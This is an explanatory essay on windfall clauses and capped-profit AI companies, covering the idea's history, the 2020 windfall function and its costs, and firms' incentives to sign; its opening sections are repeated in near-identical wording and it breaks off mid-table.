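# Windfall clauses and capped-profit companies: promises to share the wealth from AI

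## What are windfall clauses and capped-profit companies?

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to give away part of its profits if they reach a large fraction of the world's economic output. A capped-profit company limits how much each investor can earn and passes the rest to a nonprofit. Companies adopt both arrangements voluntarily. Both are meant for a future in which AI makes one firm so rich that dividing its profits only among shareholders would leave out almost everyone else. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the capped-profit design from 2019 until it restructured in October 2025.

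### The worry

The worry is that AI may take over much of the work that companies now pay people to do, and that the income from that work may then go to the owners of a few firms.

How much the first step would hurt workers depends on how easily firms can swap machines for people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, human work complements automated work and wages rise even as machines do more, but when it is above one, firms can move away from human labour and the share of income that goes to wages falls. In *The Windfall Clause*, O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) use this distinction to explain why AI might differ from earlier machines, which put people out of work for a time but left them other valuable things to do. A system that outperforms people at nearly every task would leave a displaced worker with little to retrain for. O’Keefe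 and colleagues do not predict this outcome, but a real chance of it is enough for their argument, because a company that never earns a windfall owes little or nothing.

The second step starts from the fact that wages are spread more evenly across the population than income from capital, such as dividends and rents. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that a technology that replaces labour would therefore widen inequality by moving income from wages to capital. A few very large firms may also come to dominate the AI industry. Software costs little to copy, so the biggest producer has the lowest costs, and a system that can apply what it learned in one field to another gives a company a reason to operate in many fields. O’Keefe and colleagues rightly caution that if skills transfer badly between fields, the result could instead be many separate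 monopolies, one per industry, and that economists were far from agreement on the matter at the time.

The second step can also happen without the first. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe said that most people might keep their jobs while shareholders took most of the gains. Those shareholders live mainly in a handful of countries. A government can tax the companies within its borders, but that does little for people elsewhere, so most versions of the windfall clause are global.

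### The terms

Gross world product is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. Windfall profits are a single firm's annual pre-tax profits above a large fraction of gross world product, usually 1%. Bostrom and colleagues put gross world product in 2017 at $81 trillion, so a firm would have needed $810 billion in pre-tax profit that year to reach 1%. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached 1%.

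A firm that agrees to a windfall clause is called a signatory. The other party to the contract, the distributor, receives the money and passes it on to the intended beneficiaries.

In a capped-profit company, the profit cap is the most an investor may receive, stated as a multiple of the amount invested. Someone who invests $10 million under a cap of 100 times can receive at most $1 billion. The residual is what remains for the nonprofit after the company has paid all the capped claims.

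A capped-profit company is different from a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. That form does not cap anyone's earnings or require the company to give anything away. OpenAI's business changed from a capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation in 2025.

### How the idea developed

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) only for the benefit of all humanity. He thought a firm could follow this principle and still have commercial motives. It could divide profits among its shareholders as usual up to "some very high ceiling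 (say, a trillion dollars annually)" and distribute everything above the ceiling to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral criterion. He called the promise "substantially costless" because hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling. He suggested that states could make a similar agreement, under which any state that produced more than, say, 90% of world output would share the excess equally among all.

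Bostrom had in mind a moral norm that might later be written into law and treaties. He also raised the main difficulty, writing that the guarantee would be valuable "insofar as the commitments could be trusted".

Two years later he and two colleagues, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the researcher Carrick Flynn, gave fuller reasons for sharing. One is that if building superintelligence endangers everybody, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the risk, so in fairness she should share the benefit if things go well. Another is that giving gets easier as the world gets richer. They calculate that 5% of world output would pay every person alive $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size in 2017. It would then matter much less whether the rich gave 1% or 10% than whether they gave anything at all. This seems to me the natural defence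 of a modest windfall clause, though it depends on a growth forecast that nobody can check.

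## What are windfall clauses and capped-profit companies?

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to give away part of its profits if they reach a large fraction of the world's economic output. A capped-profit company limits how much each investor can earn and passes the rest to a nonprofit. Both arrangements are voluntary and address a future in which AI makes one firm so rich that dividing its profits only among shareholders would leave out almost everyone else. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the capped-profit design from 2019 until it restructured in October 2025.

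### The worry

The worry is that AI may take over much of the work that companies now pay people to do, and that the income from that work may then go to the owners of a few firms.

How much the first step would hurt workers depends on how easily firms can swap machines for people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below one, human work complements automated work and wages rise even as machines do more, but if it is above one, firms can move away from human labour and the share of income that goes to wages falls. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) uses this distinction to explain why AI might differ from earlier machines, which threw people out of work for a time but left them other valuable things to do. A system that outperforms people at nearly every task would leave a displaced worker with little to retrain for. The paper does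 not predict this, but a real chance of it is enough for its argument, because a company that never earns a windfall owes little or nothing.

The second step starts from the fact that capital income (dividends, rents and the like) goes to fewer people than wages do. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that a technology that replaces labour would therefore widen inequality by moving income from workers to owners. The AI industry may also settle into a few very large firms. Software costs little to copy, which favours the biggest producer, and a company whose system can apply what it learned in one field to another has a reason to combine many lines of business. O'Keefe and colleagues are rightly cautious about this. They note that if skills transfer badly between fields, each industry could end up with its own monopoly, and that economists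 at the time disagreed widely on the matter.

Shareholders might take most of the gains from AI even if most people kept their jobs, as O'Keefe said in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). The companies and their investors are also based in a small number of countries, so even if a government taxed them heavily, people elsewhere might get nothing.

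### The terms

Gross world product is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Windfall profits are a firm's annual pre-tax profits above a large fraction of gross world product, usually 1%. Bostrom and colleagues put gross world product at $81 trillion in 2017, so a firm would have needed $810 billion in pre-tax profits that year to reach the threshold. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached 1%.

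A firm that agrees to a windfall clause is called a signatory. The other party to the contract, the distributor, receives the money and passes it on.

A capped-profit company limits each investor's return to a fixed multiple of the amount invested, called the profit cap. For example, someone who invests $10 million under a cap of 100 times can receive at most $1 billion. After the company has paid all the capped claims, the remaining money, called the residual, goes to the nonprofit.

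A capped-profit company is different from a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Being a public benefit corporation does not cap anyone's earnings or oblige the company to give anything away. OpenAI's business changed from a capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation in 2025.

### How the idea developed

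The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) only for the benefit of all humanity. He thought this was compatible with commercial motives. A firm could divide its profits among shareholders as usual up to "some very high ceiling (say, a trillion dollars annually)" and distribute everything above the ceiling to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral criterion. Since hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling, the promise would be "substantially costless". He extended the idea to countries, which could agree that any state whose output passed, say, 90% of the world's would share the excess equally among all.

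Bostrom had in mind a moral norm that might later be written into law and treaties. He acknowledged the main difficulty, which is trust, when he wrote that the guarantee would be valuable "insofar as the commitments could be trusted".

His later paper with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, two researchers at the same institute, gave fuller reasons for sharing. If building superintelligence endangers everybody, then a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the risk, and fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. The paper also argues that generosity costs less as the world gets richer. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output would pay every person alive $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. Whether the rich gave 1% or 10% would then matter much less than whether they gave anything at all.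 That is a good defence of even a modest windfall clause, though it depends on unprecedented growth.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Asilomar, California, that led to the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Principle 15, "Shared Prosperity", is that the wealth AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Principle 23, which is close to Bostrom's own wording, is that superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization". More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the principles. Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality*, connected the shared prosperity principle to the decades-long growth in the gap between rich and poor. But the principles set no threshold or amount for sharing wealth, and signing them did not oblige a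 company to pay anything.

Meanwhile Bostrom's clause had made no progress, because people at the Future of Humanity Institute were unsure whether company directors, who owe duties to their shareholders, could lawfully promise to give away a future fortune. In the summer of 2018 they asked an intern, Cullen O'Keefe, to look into it, and he concluded that directors could.

Before he and his co-authors published anything, OpenAI had created a different mechanism. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, and by early 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The announcement presented this as a way to raise capital without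 giving up the mission and did not mention Bostrom's clause.

The windfall clause first appeared in a short conference paper. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, described a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI. They wanted the promise in force before any one firm had a serious prospect of such profits. The full report, by the same six authors, followed in 2020. Most importantly, it turned the norm into a contract. Bostrom had asked for all profits above a fixed trillion dollars, which was about 1.2% of gross world product in 2017. The report instead proposed a rising share of profits above a threshold that moves with the world economy. Because the threshold depends only on the size of profits, it also avoids arguments about which profits came from AI.

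OpenAI helped fund the report. O'Keefe, its lead author, gave an OpenAI address for correspondence and was working on policy there by the time the report came out. The other people and funders involved were also part of a small circle. Dafoe and Flynn were co-authors, and the Future of Life Institute contributed money. These ties are a reason for caution where the report discusses what AI companies are likely to want or cites OpenAI's capped-profit structure as a precedent. They don't weaken the legal argument, which rests on public statutes and court cases. O'Keefe and colleagues did, however, write that they were not very confident that firms should, all things considered, adopt the clause.

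### Four forms of promise

The windfall clause and the profit cap are among the arrangements for giving away business wealth. They differ in what triggers the payment and who has to give something up.

| Form | What triggers the payment | Who gives something up | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of a firm's profits | The firm's annual profits pass a threshold | The firm, and through it all its shareholders | Windfall clause |
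| A cap on each investor's return | An investor has received the agreed multiple | Each capped investor | OpenAI LP |
| A charity's fixed block of shares | Nothing further: the charity is an owner from the start | The other owners, whose part of the company is smaller | Industrial foundations |
| A personal giving pledge | A person grows rich or sells shares | That person | Giving Pledge, Founders Pledge |

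How much each arrangement would share depends on what triggers it. A very successful company whose profits never came near 1% of gross world product might owe next to nothing under a windfall clause, while a charity that owned a tenth of its shares would collect a tenth of every dividend. Under a profit cap, the amount shared would depend on how much investors had put in. If they invested $1 billion with a cap of 100 times their investment, the nonprofit would start to receive money after $100 billion of payouts, which a very successful company could manage in some years. If they invested $100 billion under the same cap, payouts would have to reach $10 trillion first.

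Share ownership is the oldest of these methods. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling interest in a business. It commonly spends the dividends on charity, although the law does not require it to. Google made a looser promise when it went public in 2004, to contribute about 1% of its equity and profits "in some form" to a foundation, and it followed through the next year.

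The Giving Pledge, a personal pledge that Bill and Melinda Gates started with Warren Buffett, asks billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth but is not legally binding. Technology entrepreneurs who sign the Founders Pledge make a binding commitment to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Both pledges cover only the people who sign. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to approach firms, because far fewer firms than individuals could plausibly earn a windfall, and it is easier to guess which ones.

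A company can also combine these forms. It could promise to issue new shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value pass some level, which would dilute everyone else's holdings. It could also put a lifetime limit on the dividends from each share and donate the excess. O'Keefe and colleagues find such limits attractive because they fall directly on the few investors who would otherwise become extremely rich. But the company would end up with shareholders who can never receive another dividend and so have no financial reason to care how it does.

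### Why promise early?

Companies sometimes offer to share a windfall without having promised to. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this as a precedent for the windfall clause, but it better illustrates what the clause is supposed to replace. The company chose the amount and the timing, nobody in the Congo had a right to the money, and one official could refuse it on everyone's behalf.

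An early promise gives someone else a claim on the windfall, and it costs the firm far less than a late one. A firm with a small chance of a distant windfall gives up very little by promising part of it, while a firm that expects the money soon would give up far more. By then, its directors would also find the promise harder to justify to shareholders, and the firm could afford to fight anyone who tried to make it share. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues called their project time-sensitive.

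Bostrom and colleagues also argue that while nobody knows who will build the most advanced AI, almost everybody should want a scheme that shares the gains. Like people who buy insurance, most would prefer a secure share to a small chance of owning everything. The argument weakens as it becomes clearer who is likely to win. This was already partly clear by 2020, when a small number of firms had most of the talent, data and computing power.

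Psychological studies of charitable giving also find that people give more when they commit in advance, partly because giving up money they already have feels worse than giving up money they have yet to receive. The studies were of individuals, so they apply more to the people who run a company than to the company itself.

The drawback of promising early is that the parties must settle the terms before they know what the economy will look like. They will be tempted to leave room for changes, and a promise that its maker can rewrite is not so different from a gift. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, it described its leaders as committed to the mission "legally and personally", but it left such room by writing of the structure that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

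## How much would a windfall clause make a company pay?

A company whose profits equalled 2% of gross world product would give away about a tenth of those profits under the formula in the 2020 windfall clause report. The formula, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the windfall function, calculates what a firm owes each year from its profits as a share of gross world product. They offer it as a proof of concept and expect a final version to look different, but its numbers are specific enough to apply to real companies.

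### The windfall function

The function works like an income tax with four brackets, and each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. The dollar amounts below use world output of $126.3 trillion, the International Monetary Fund's projection for 2026 in its *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026).

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on profits in this bracket | The bracket in 2026 dollars | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
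|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $126 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | $11.4 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | $2.28 trillion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | Above $12.6 trillion | Half of every further dollar |

A company with profits of 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 2%. The second bracket comes to 0.009% of gross world product and the third to 0.2%. The company would therefore owe 0.209% of gross world product, or a little over 10% of its profits.

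O'Keefe and colleagues also give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, according to a forecast based on OECD estimates. Both figures are in 2010 dollars. The firm gives nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. In total it owes $488.12 billion, or 9.8% of its profits.

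A firm exactly at the windfall threshold owes 0.9% of its total profits, one at five times the threshold owes 16%, and one at ten times owes 18%.

### The six aims behind it

O'Keefe and colleagues chose this shape to meet six aims, including transparency, meaning that outsiders can easily check what a company owes. The calculation needs only two numbers: the company's profits, from accounts that include its subsidiaries, and a public estimate of world output such as the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), which gives $118.35 trillion for 2025. The IMF's figure for the same year is $118.2 trillion, a small difference that would change a windfall-earning company's bill by about $330 million. The difference could be much larger if the contract does not say how to convert currencies, which it could do in one sentence. The IMF projects world output for 2026 of $126.3 trillion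 at market exchange rates, but $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that the same goods cost less in some countries. Using purchasing power parity would raise the windfall threshold from $1.26 trillion to $2.23 trillion.

The payments should also keep pace with the world economy, an aim the report calls scale-sensitivity. Under the IMF projections, the windfall threshold will rise to $1.58 trillion by 2031 without renegotiation. Bostrom's fixed ceiling of a trillion dollars would have fallen to about 0.6% of world output by then.

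The function does less well on adequacy, which requires the money to be in proportion to the problems it is for. The $488 billion in the 2060 example would be about $49 a year for each person in a world of ten billion. A fund that size could do a great deal for the very poorest people, but it could not replace lost wages. A single firm would need profits of more than 16% of world output to give away 5% of that output, the share in Bostrom's calculation of a $40,000 income for everyone.

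The 1% bracket has a different aim, which is to have companies pay something before any windfall arrives. Small payments get a signatory used to paying, show whether the arrangement works, and give the distributor a reason to set up its procedures while little money is at stake. They also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding. A typical Fortune 500 company already gives about 1% of its profits to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues think it unlikely that any firm would skip this bracket, which seems right, since even a company that more than doubled its profits every year would take about three years to cross it.

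The fifth aim, incentive alignment, means that a company should always be better off earning more, so the rates apply bracket by bracket. Suppose instead that a company owed 20% of all its profits once they reached 1% of gross world product. In 2026, a firm just below that threshold would owe $11.4 billion, and one more dollar of profit would raise its bill to $253 billion. Its profits would have to reach about $1.56 trillion before its shareholders were as well off as they were at $1.26 trillion. A firm expecting profits between those two amounts would do better to hold them down, for instance by constructing unneeded buildings. With brackets, the first billion dollars above the threshold adds only $200 million to the bill.

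Brackets do not entirely remove the temptation to waste money. The rate on each additional dollar of profit still jumps from 1% to 20% at the threshold, so wasting a dollar costs shareholders 80 cents above the threshold, compared with 99 cents below it.

The last aim is to keep signatories able to invest and to compete with rivals that refused to sign. The function protects smaller signatories by charging them nothing, and a firm with profits above 1% of world output is unlikely to be struggling. But above the threshold, the clause amounts to a second corporate income tax, at a rate just below the American one.

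### What companies would owe today

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits reached even the 1% bracket. At least two technology companies have since reached it.

One is the chipmaker Nvidia, which reported operating income of $63.7 billion and $77.5 billion in its last two quarters. That totals $141.2 billion in the six months to October 2026, already more than the annual profit of $126.3 billion at which the bracket begins. Operating income leaves out interest and gains on investments, so it is not quite the same as pre-tax profit. But Nvidia's net income for the same six months was $125 billion after tax, and adding the tax back brings pre-tax profit above the threshold too.

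If Nvidia kept earning at the pace of its latest quarter, it would make about $310 billion a year, or 0.25% of world output. A signatory with those profits would owe $1.8 billion, or 0.6% of its profits, because the clause would take 1% of the $184 billion above its threshold. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the last quarter.

Nvidia would be an odd signatory, though, because it makes its money mainly by selling chips, and the windfall clause is for firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall. Data centres bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so AI accounts for most of its profits. If only developers of AI models signed, the clause would not cover one of the largest fortunes AI has produced so far.

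The other company is Google's parent, Alphabet, which had operating income of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that pace it would make $162 billion in a year, on which a signatory would owe $360 million. Those figures leave out Alphabet's investments. It lost $8.66 billion on shares in other companies that quarter, after gaining $99.03 billion the quarter before on its stakes in SpaceX, the AI developer Anthropic and others, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Counting both the gain and the loss would more than triple the payment, to about $1.3 billion.

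Swings like this matter more near the windfall threshold. Because the function applies to each year separately, a firm with uneven profits pays more than a firm with the same total profits spread evenly. Two years of profits at 1% of gross world product would cost a company a total of 0.018% of a year's world output. One year at 0.5% followed by one at 1.5% would cost 0.113%, about six times as much. Averaging profits over several years would fix this but delay payment.

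OpenAI or Anthropic would owe its first dollar once its pre-tax profits passed $126 billion a year. That would take about $630 billion in revenue at a profit margin of 20%, or about $190 billion at Nvidia's operating margin of 67%. Reaching the windfall threshold would take ten times as much revenue at the same margin. Alphabet's accounts show that a rise in an AI developer's value can appear in an investor's profits even if the developer has earned nothing. A clause signed by Anthropic alone would not cover that gain.

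### The expected cost of signing

The expected cost of signing early is the size of the future payments multiplied by the chance of owing them, discounted because the money would be due far in the future.

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate this cost for a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion in their example. They set the windfall in 2060, based on AI researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at all economically relevant tasks. The firm owes $488.12 billion a year forever if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. They discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly what internet software firms pay for capital, by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting.

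The first payment is 41 years away, so each dollar of it counts for 0.9 multiplied by itself 41 times, or about 1.3 cents. Adding up all the later payments as well makes the total ten times as large:

$488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ × 10 = $64.9 billion

A 1% chance of owing that amount has an expected cost of $649 million. This figure is discounted by multiplying by 0.9 for each year, but discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 is equivalent to a rate of about 11.1%, which makes a large difference over four decades. Dividing by 1.1 gives an expected cost of $1.08 billion, two-thirds more than the published figure.

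The chance of success and the date of the first payment matter more than this correction. All figures below are in 2010 dollars, as seen from 2019.

| Chance of a windfall | First payment | Multiplying by 0.9 a year | Dividing by 1.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2060 | $0.65 billion | $1.08 billion |
| 10% | 2060 | $6.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | 2040 | $5.3 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 10% | 2040 | $53 billion | $73 billion |

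The assumption that payments never grow also keeps the estimate low. If they grew by 3% a year after 2060, the $1.08 billion would become about $1.5 billion.

To show that the cost is bearable, O'Keefe and colleagues compare it with the cash donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave $414 million in 2010 dollars. Their estimate is about 60% higher than Gilead's donations, and the corrected estimate of $1.08 billion is 2.6 times as high. But the comparison makes the clause look too expensive, because Gilead gave its money in a single year, whereas the $1.08 billion is the cost of the whole promise. Spread over equal yearly payments forever, it would be $108 million a year, about a quarter of what Gilead gave.

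Signing does not become a worse bargain as the odds of a windfall improve, even though the figures in the table get larger. A company with a 10% chance of paying also has a 10% chance of earning the $5 trillion. Whatever the odds, it promises 9.8% of the windfall profits.

For a company already in the 1% bracket, part of the cost is immediate and certain. A signatory with Nvidia's profits would owe $1.8 billion a year, which is more than either estimate of the whole expected cost at a 1% chance, even after adjusting for inflation since 2010.

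### Other ways to set the payment

The simplest changes are to the thresholds and rates. The rate could also rise along a smooth curve, which would remove the jump from 1% to 20% but make the amount owed harder for outsiders to check.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it especially promising to base payments on a company's market value (the total price of its shares) instead of its profits. Managers can make profits look small, but they cannot push down the share price without upsetting shareholders. Market value also reflects the profits investors expect, so payments could begin before the windfall arrives. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Share prices also swing widely. According to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), Alphabet's fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading on the day of its third-quarter results, and its highest price over the previous year was 53% above its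 lowest. A company that had not sold shares to the public would have no daily share price to use.

The company could also pay in shares. At signing, it could give a nonprofit contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares if a stated event happens, in this case windfall profits. If the company had 900 million shares and the bonds became 100 million new ones, the nonprofit would own 10% of the company and every other owner's part would shrink by a tenth. The nonprofit would keep its stake even if profits later fell below the threshold. But its percentage would not rise with profits, as it does under the brackets, and it might have to sell shares to get much cash. Nvidia, for example, pays a quarterly dividend of 25 cents a share out of earnings of $2.70.

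A company's obligation could also depend on how likely it seems, when it signs, to earn a windfall. Companies with a better chance would promise a smaller share, so that signing had about the same expected cost for each. If a company with a 1% chance promised 20% of its windfall, one with a 10% chance would promise only 2%. This might bring in the leading companies, but those most likely to pay would owe the smallest share.

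None of these options deals with tax, which O'Keefe and colleagues left out because of its complexity. At the time, American companies could deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of their taxable income. Payments under the windfall function exceed 10% of a company's profits once it earns about 1.9% of gross world product. Above that level, the company would pay tax on some of the money it had given away, and at a 21% tax rate its shareholders would keep roughly 60 cents of each additional dollar of profit.

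### Would any company ever owe a windfall payment?

Some people doubt that any firm will earn enough to owe a substantial sum. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause is meant for an unlikely event, so having no effect in ordinary times is not a defect. They think such profits are possible because AI could transform the economy to an unprecedented degree. They hope a better payment function would make payments neither too likely nor too unlikely. Harms that occur without a windfall would need other policies.

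Existing companies are closer to the threshold than they used to be. In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, would have had to multiply its profits by about seventeen to reach 1% of gross world product. At its latest pace, Nvidia would have to multiply its profits by four. Its operating income rose 115% in the past year, and two more years of such growth would take it just past the threshold. This is not a forecast, since companies of that size rarely keep doubling their income.

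The top bracket has also become easier to reach. O'Keefe and colleagues found it difficult to imagine profits above 10% of world output, since a firm with a 20% margin, which they considered unusually high, would need sales equal to half of world output. A firm with Nvidia's margin would need sales equal to 15% of world output.

If no company ever gets that rich, the reply to the objection is good, because the clause costs almost nothing and there is no fortune to share. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the clause could do some good even then, by making people less anxious about what AI might do to them. That seems optimistic, since people would have to know about the promise and trust it.

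The reply is much weaker if AI makes many people poorer while its profits are split among several firms. Ten companies that each made profits of 0.9% of gross world product would together earn 9% of it, or $11.4 trillion in 2026. They would owe about $100 billion in total, whereas a single company with the same total profits would owe $2 trillion. Competition could also push prices down so far that customers got most of the gains and no firm had a windfall to share. Workers who had lost their jobs to AI would then receive nothing from the clause.

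A lower threshold would cover more of these cases. If the 20% rate began at 0.1% of gross world product, a signatory with Nvidia's present profits would owe about $37 billion a year instead of $1.8 billion. But signing would then be expensive from the start, and the case for asking companies to sign depends largely on signing being cheap.

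## Would AI companies sign, and what would signing do to competition between them?

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause since O'Keefe and colleagues published the full proposal in 2020. They gave firms three reasons to sign: customers would think better of them, recruitment would be cheaper, and governments would be less likely to seize their assets or tax them heavily. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and little of it concerns promises to share profits that are distant and unlikely.

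### Why a firm might sign

Some studies have found that companies with a good record on social responsibility also tend to make more money. But profitable companies can afford to give more, so the correlation does not show how much a new promise would earn. In *The Market for Virtue* (2006), which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, David Vogel sees a business case only for firms that build their identity on social responsibility and firms whose well-known brands attract activists. The makers of popular chatbots arguably belong in the second group, but they would benefit from signing only if their customers cared about a payment that will probably never be made.

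On recruitment, a 2013 study by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Even a small part of that saving would cover the cost of signing, which is about $108 million a year for a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall in 2060. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A company of that size with average pay of $400,000 would save $108 million by paying 5% less, or perhaps 8% less after allowing for inflation, since the cost is in 2010 dollars.

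But the study does not show that a pledge would produce such a saving. It compares firms with different overall reputations, and those firms may differ in other ways too. A reputation also takes years to build, while a windfall clause is a single contract. Some experimental evidence suggests that people work harder for an employer that gives to charity. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but it does not show whether people would accept lower pay.

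AI researchers have unusual power over their employers. In 2018, after staff protested over military work, Google stopped bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that whether a firm signed would probably depend heavily on employees' enthusiasm and on whether managers liked the idea.

The third reason is political. A government might hesitate to seize a company that had promised its citizens a share of the profits, and other countries expecting a share would object if it did. Much of the research that O'Keefe and colleagues cite on this point comes from mining and other extractive industries, where companies pay for local projects to keep the goodwill of people who could obstruct them. Those people can see a new clinic or school, but a windfall clause would give citizens almost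 nothing until profits were enormous, and a government might seize the company before then.

The pledge could also make a firm behave worse. Psychologists call it moral licensing when people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad, and a firm might use its pledge as political cover in the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause is worth having despite this risk, but they want civil society groups to keep up the pressure on signatories.

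### Why willingness should fall over time

The benefits of signing begin at once, while the costs come decades later, if at all. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue that a firm could gain from signing even if the benefits and costs were the same size, because money now is worth more than money later.

This argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance of a windfall rises tenfold, so does the expected cost of a pledge, but job applicants and customers will not be ten times more impressed. The firm would therefore have less reason to sign the same pledge. Political risk may be an exception, because a firm about to become extremely rich has more to fear from governments.

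O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the firms closest to a windfall should be the least willing to sign. They use this to answer the worry that signing would look like a boast about a firm's prospects, arguing that if managers look after shareholders' interests, signing is evidence that the firm does not expect a windfall soon. But this is a problem for the clause, because the firms that sign may be the ones that will never have to pay.

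### Would investors go elsewhere?

Investors might prefer companies that have not signed, because those companies could offer them the whole of any windfall. Suppose half of a company's value comes from the chance of a windfall, and the company has promised to give away a tenth of that windfall. Its shares would be worth 5% less than those of an identical company that had not signed, and it would have to issue about 5% more shares to raise the same money. In a close race, companies that signed could fall behind for lack of capital.

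O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. Their best answer is for the signatory to pay the distributor in shares instead of cash. The company could then raise money by selling new preferred shares with first claim on windfall profits, so the new investors would lose nothing to the clause. If the company had $100 billion to pay out and the new investors were entitled to the first $60 billion, a distributor with a tenth of the remaining claims would get $4 billion instead of $10 billion.

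This solves the investors' problem by making the distributor's claim less secure. Each time the company sold senior shares to raise money, more investors would have claims ahead of the distributor's, and the distributor's shares would carry no vote. Managers would owe the distributor the same legal duties they owe other shareholders, but they would also have good business reasons to keep selling senior shares. Limiting those sales would protect the distributor but bring back some of the investors' problem.

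Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 suggests that investors will tolerate some sharing. The company had already set aside 5% of its shares for public causes. It still sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, above its marketed range of $70 to $78 (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). But investors could work out the cost of that 5% in advance, and they might be warier of a clause that took 20% or 50% of each additional dollar of profit.

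### What if every competitor signed?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue that a windfall clause could make competition safer if all the rivals signed. They start from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which firms race to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most of life in practically irreversible ways. Precautions slow a firm down, so each firm is tempted to skimp on them.

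| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms (n) | How many are racing | 2 |
| Capability (c) | How fast a firm could build the AI without precautions, with every value from 0 to a maximum (μ) equally likely | Maximum of 2 |
| Safety (s) | The chance of avoiding disaster if this firm wins | Chosen by each firm, from 0 to 1 |
| Enmity (e) | How bad a rival's victory is for a firm, as a fraction of how bad a disaster is | 0.5 |
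| Pledged share (τ) | The part of the prize that the winner gives away | From 0 to 1 |
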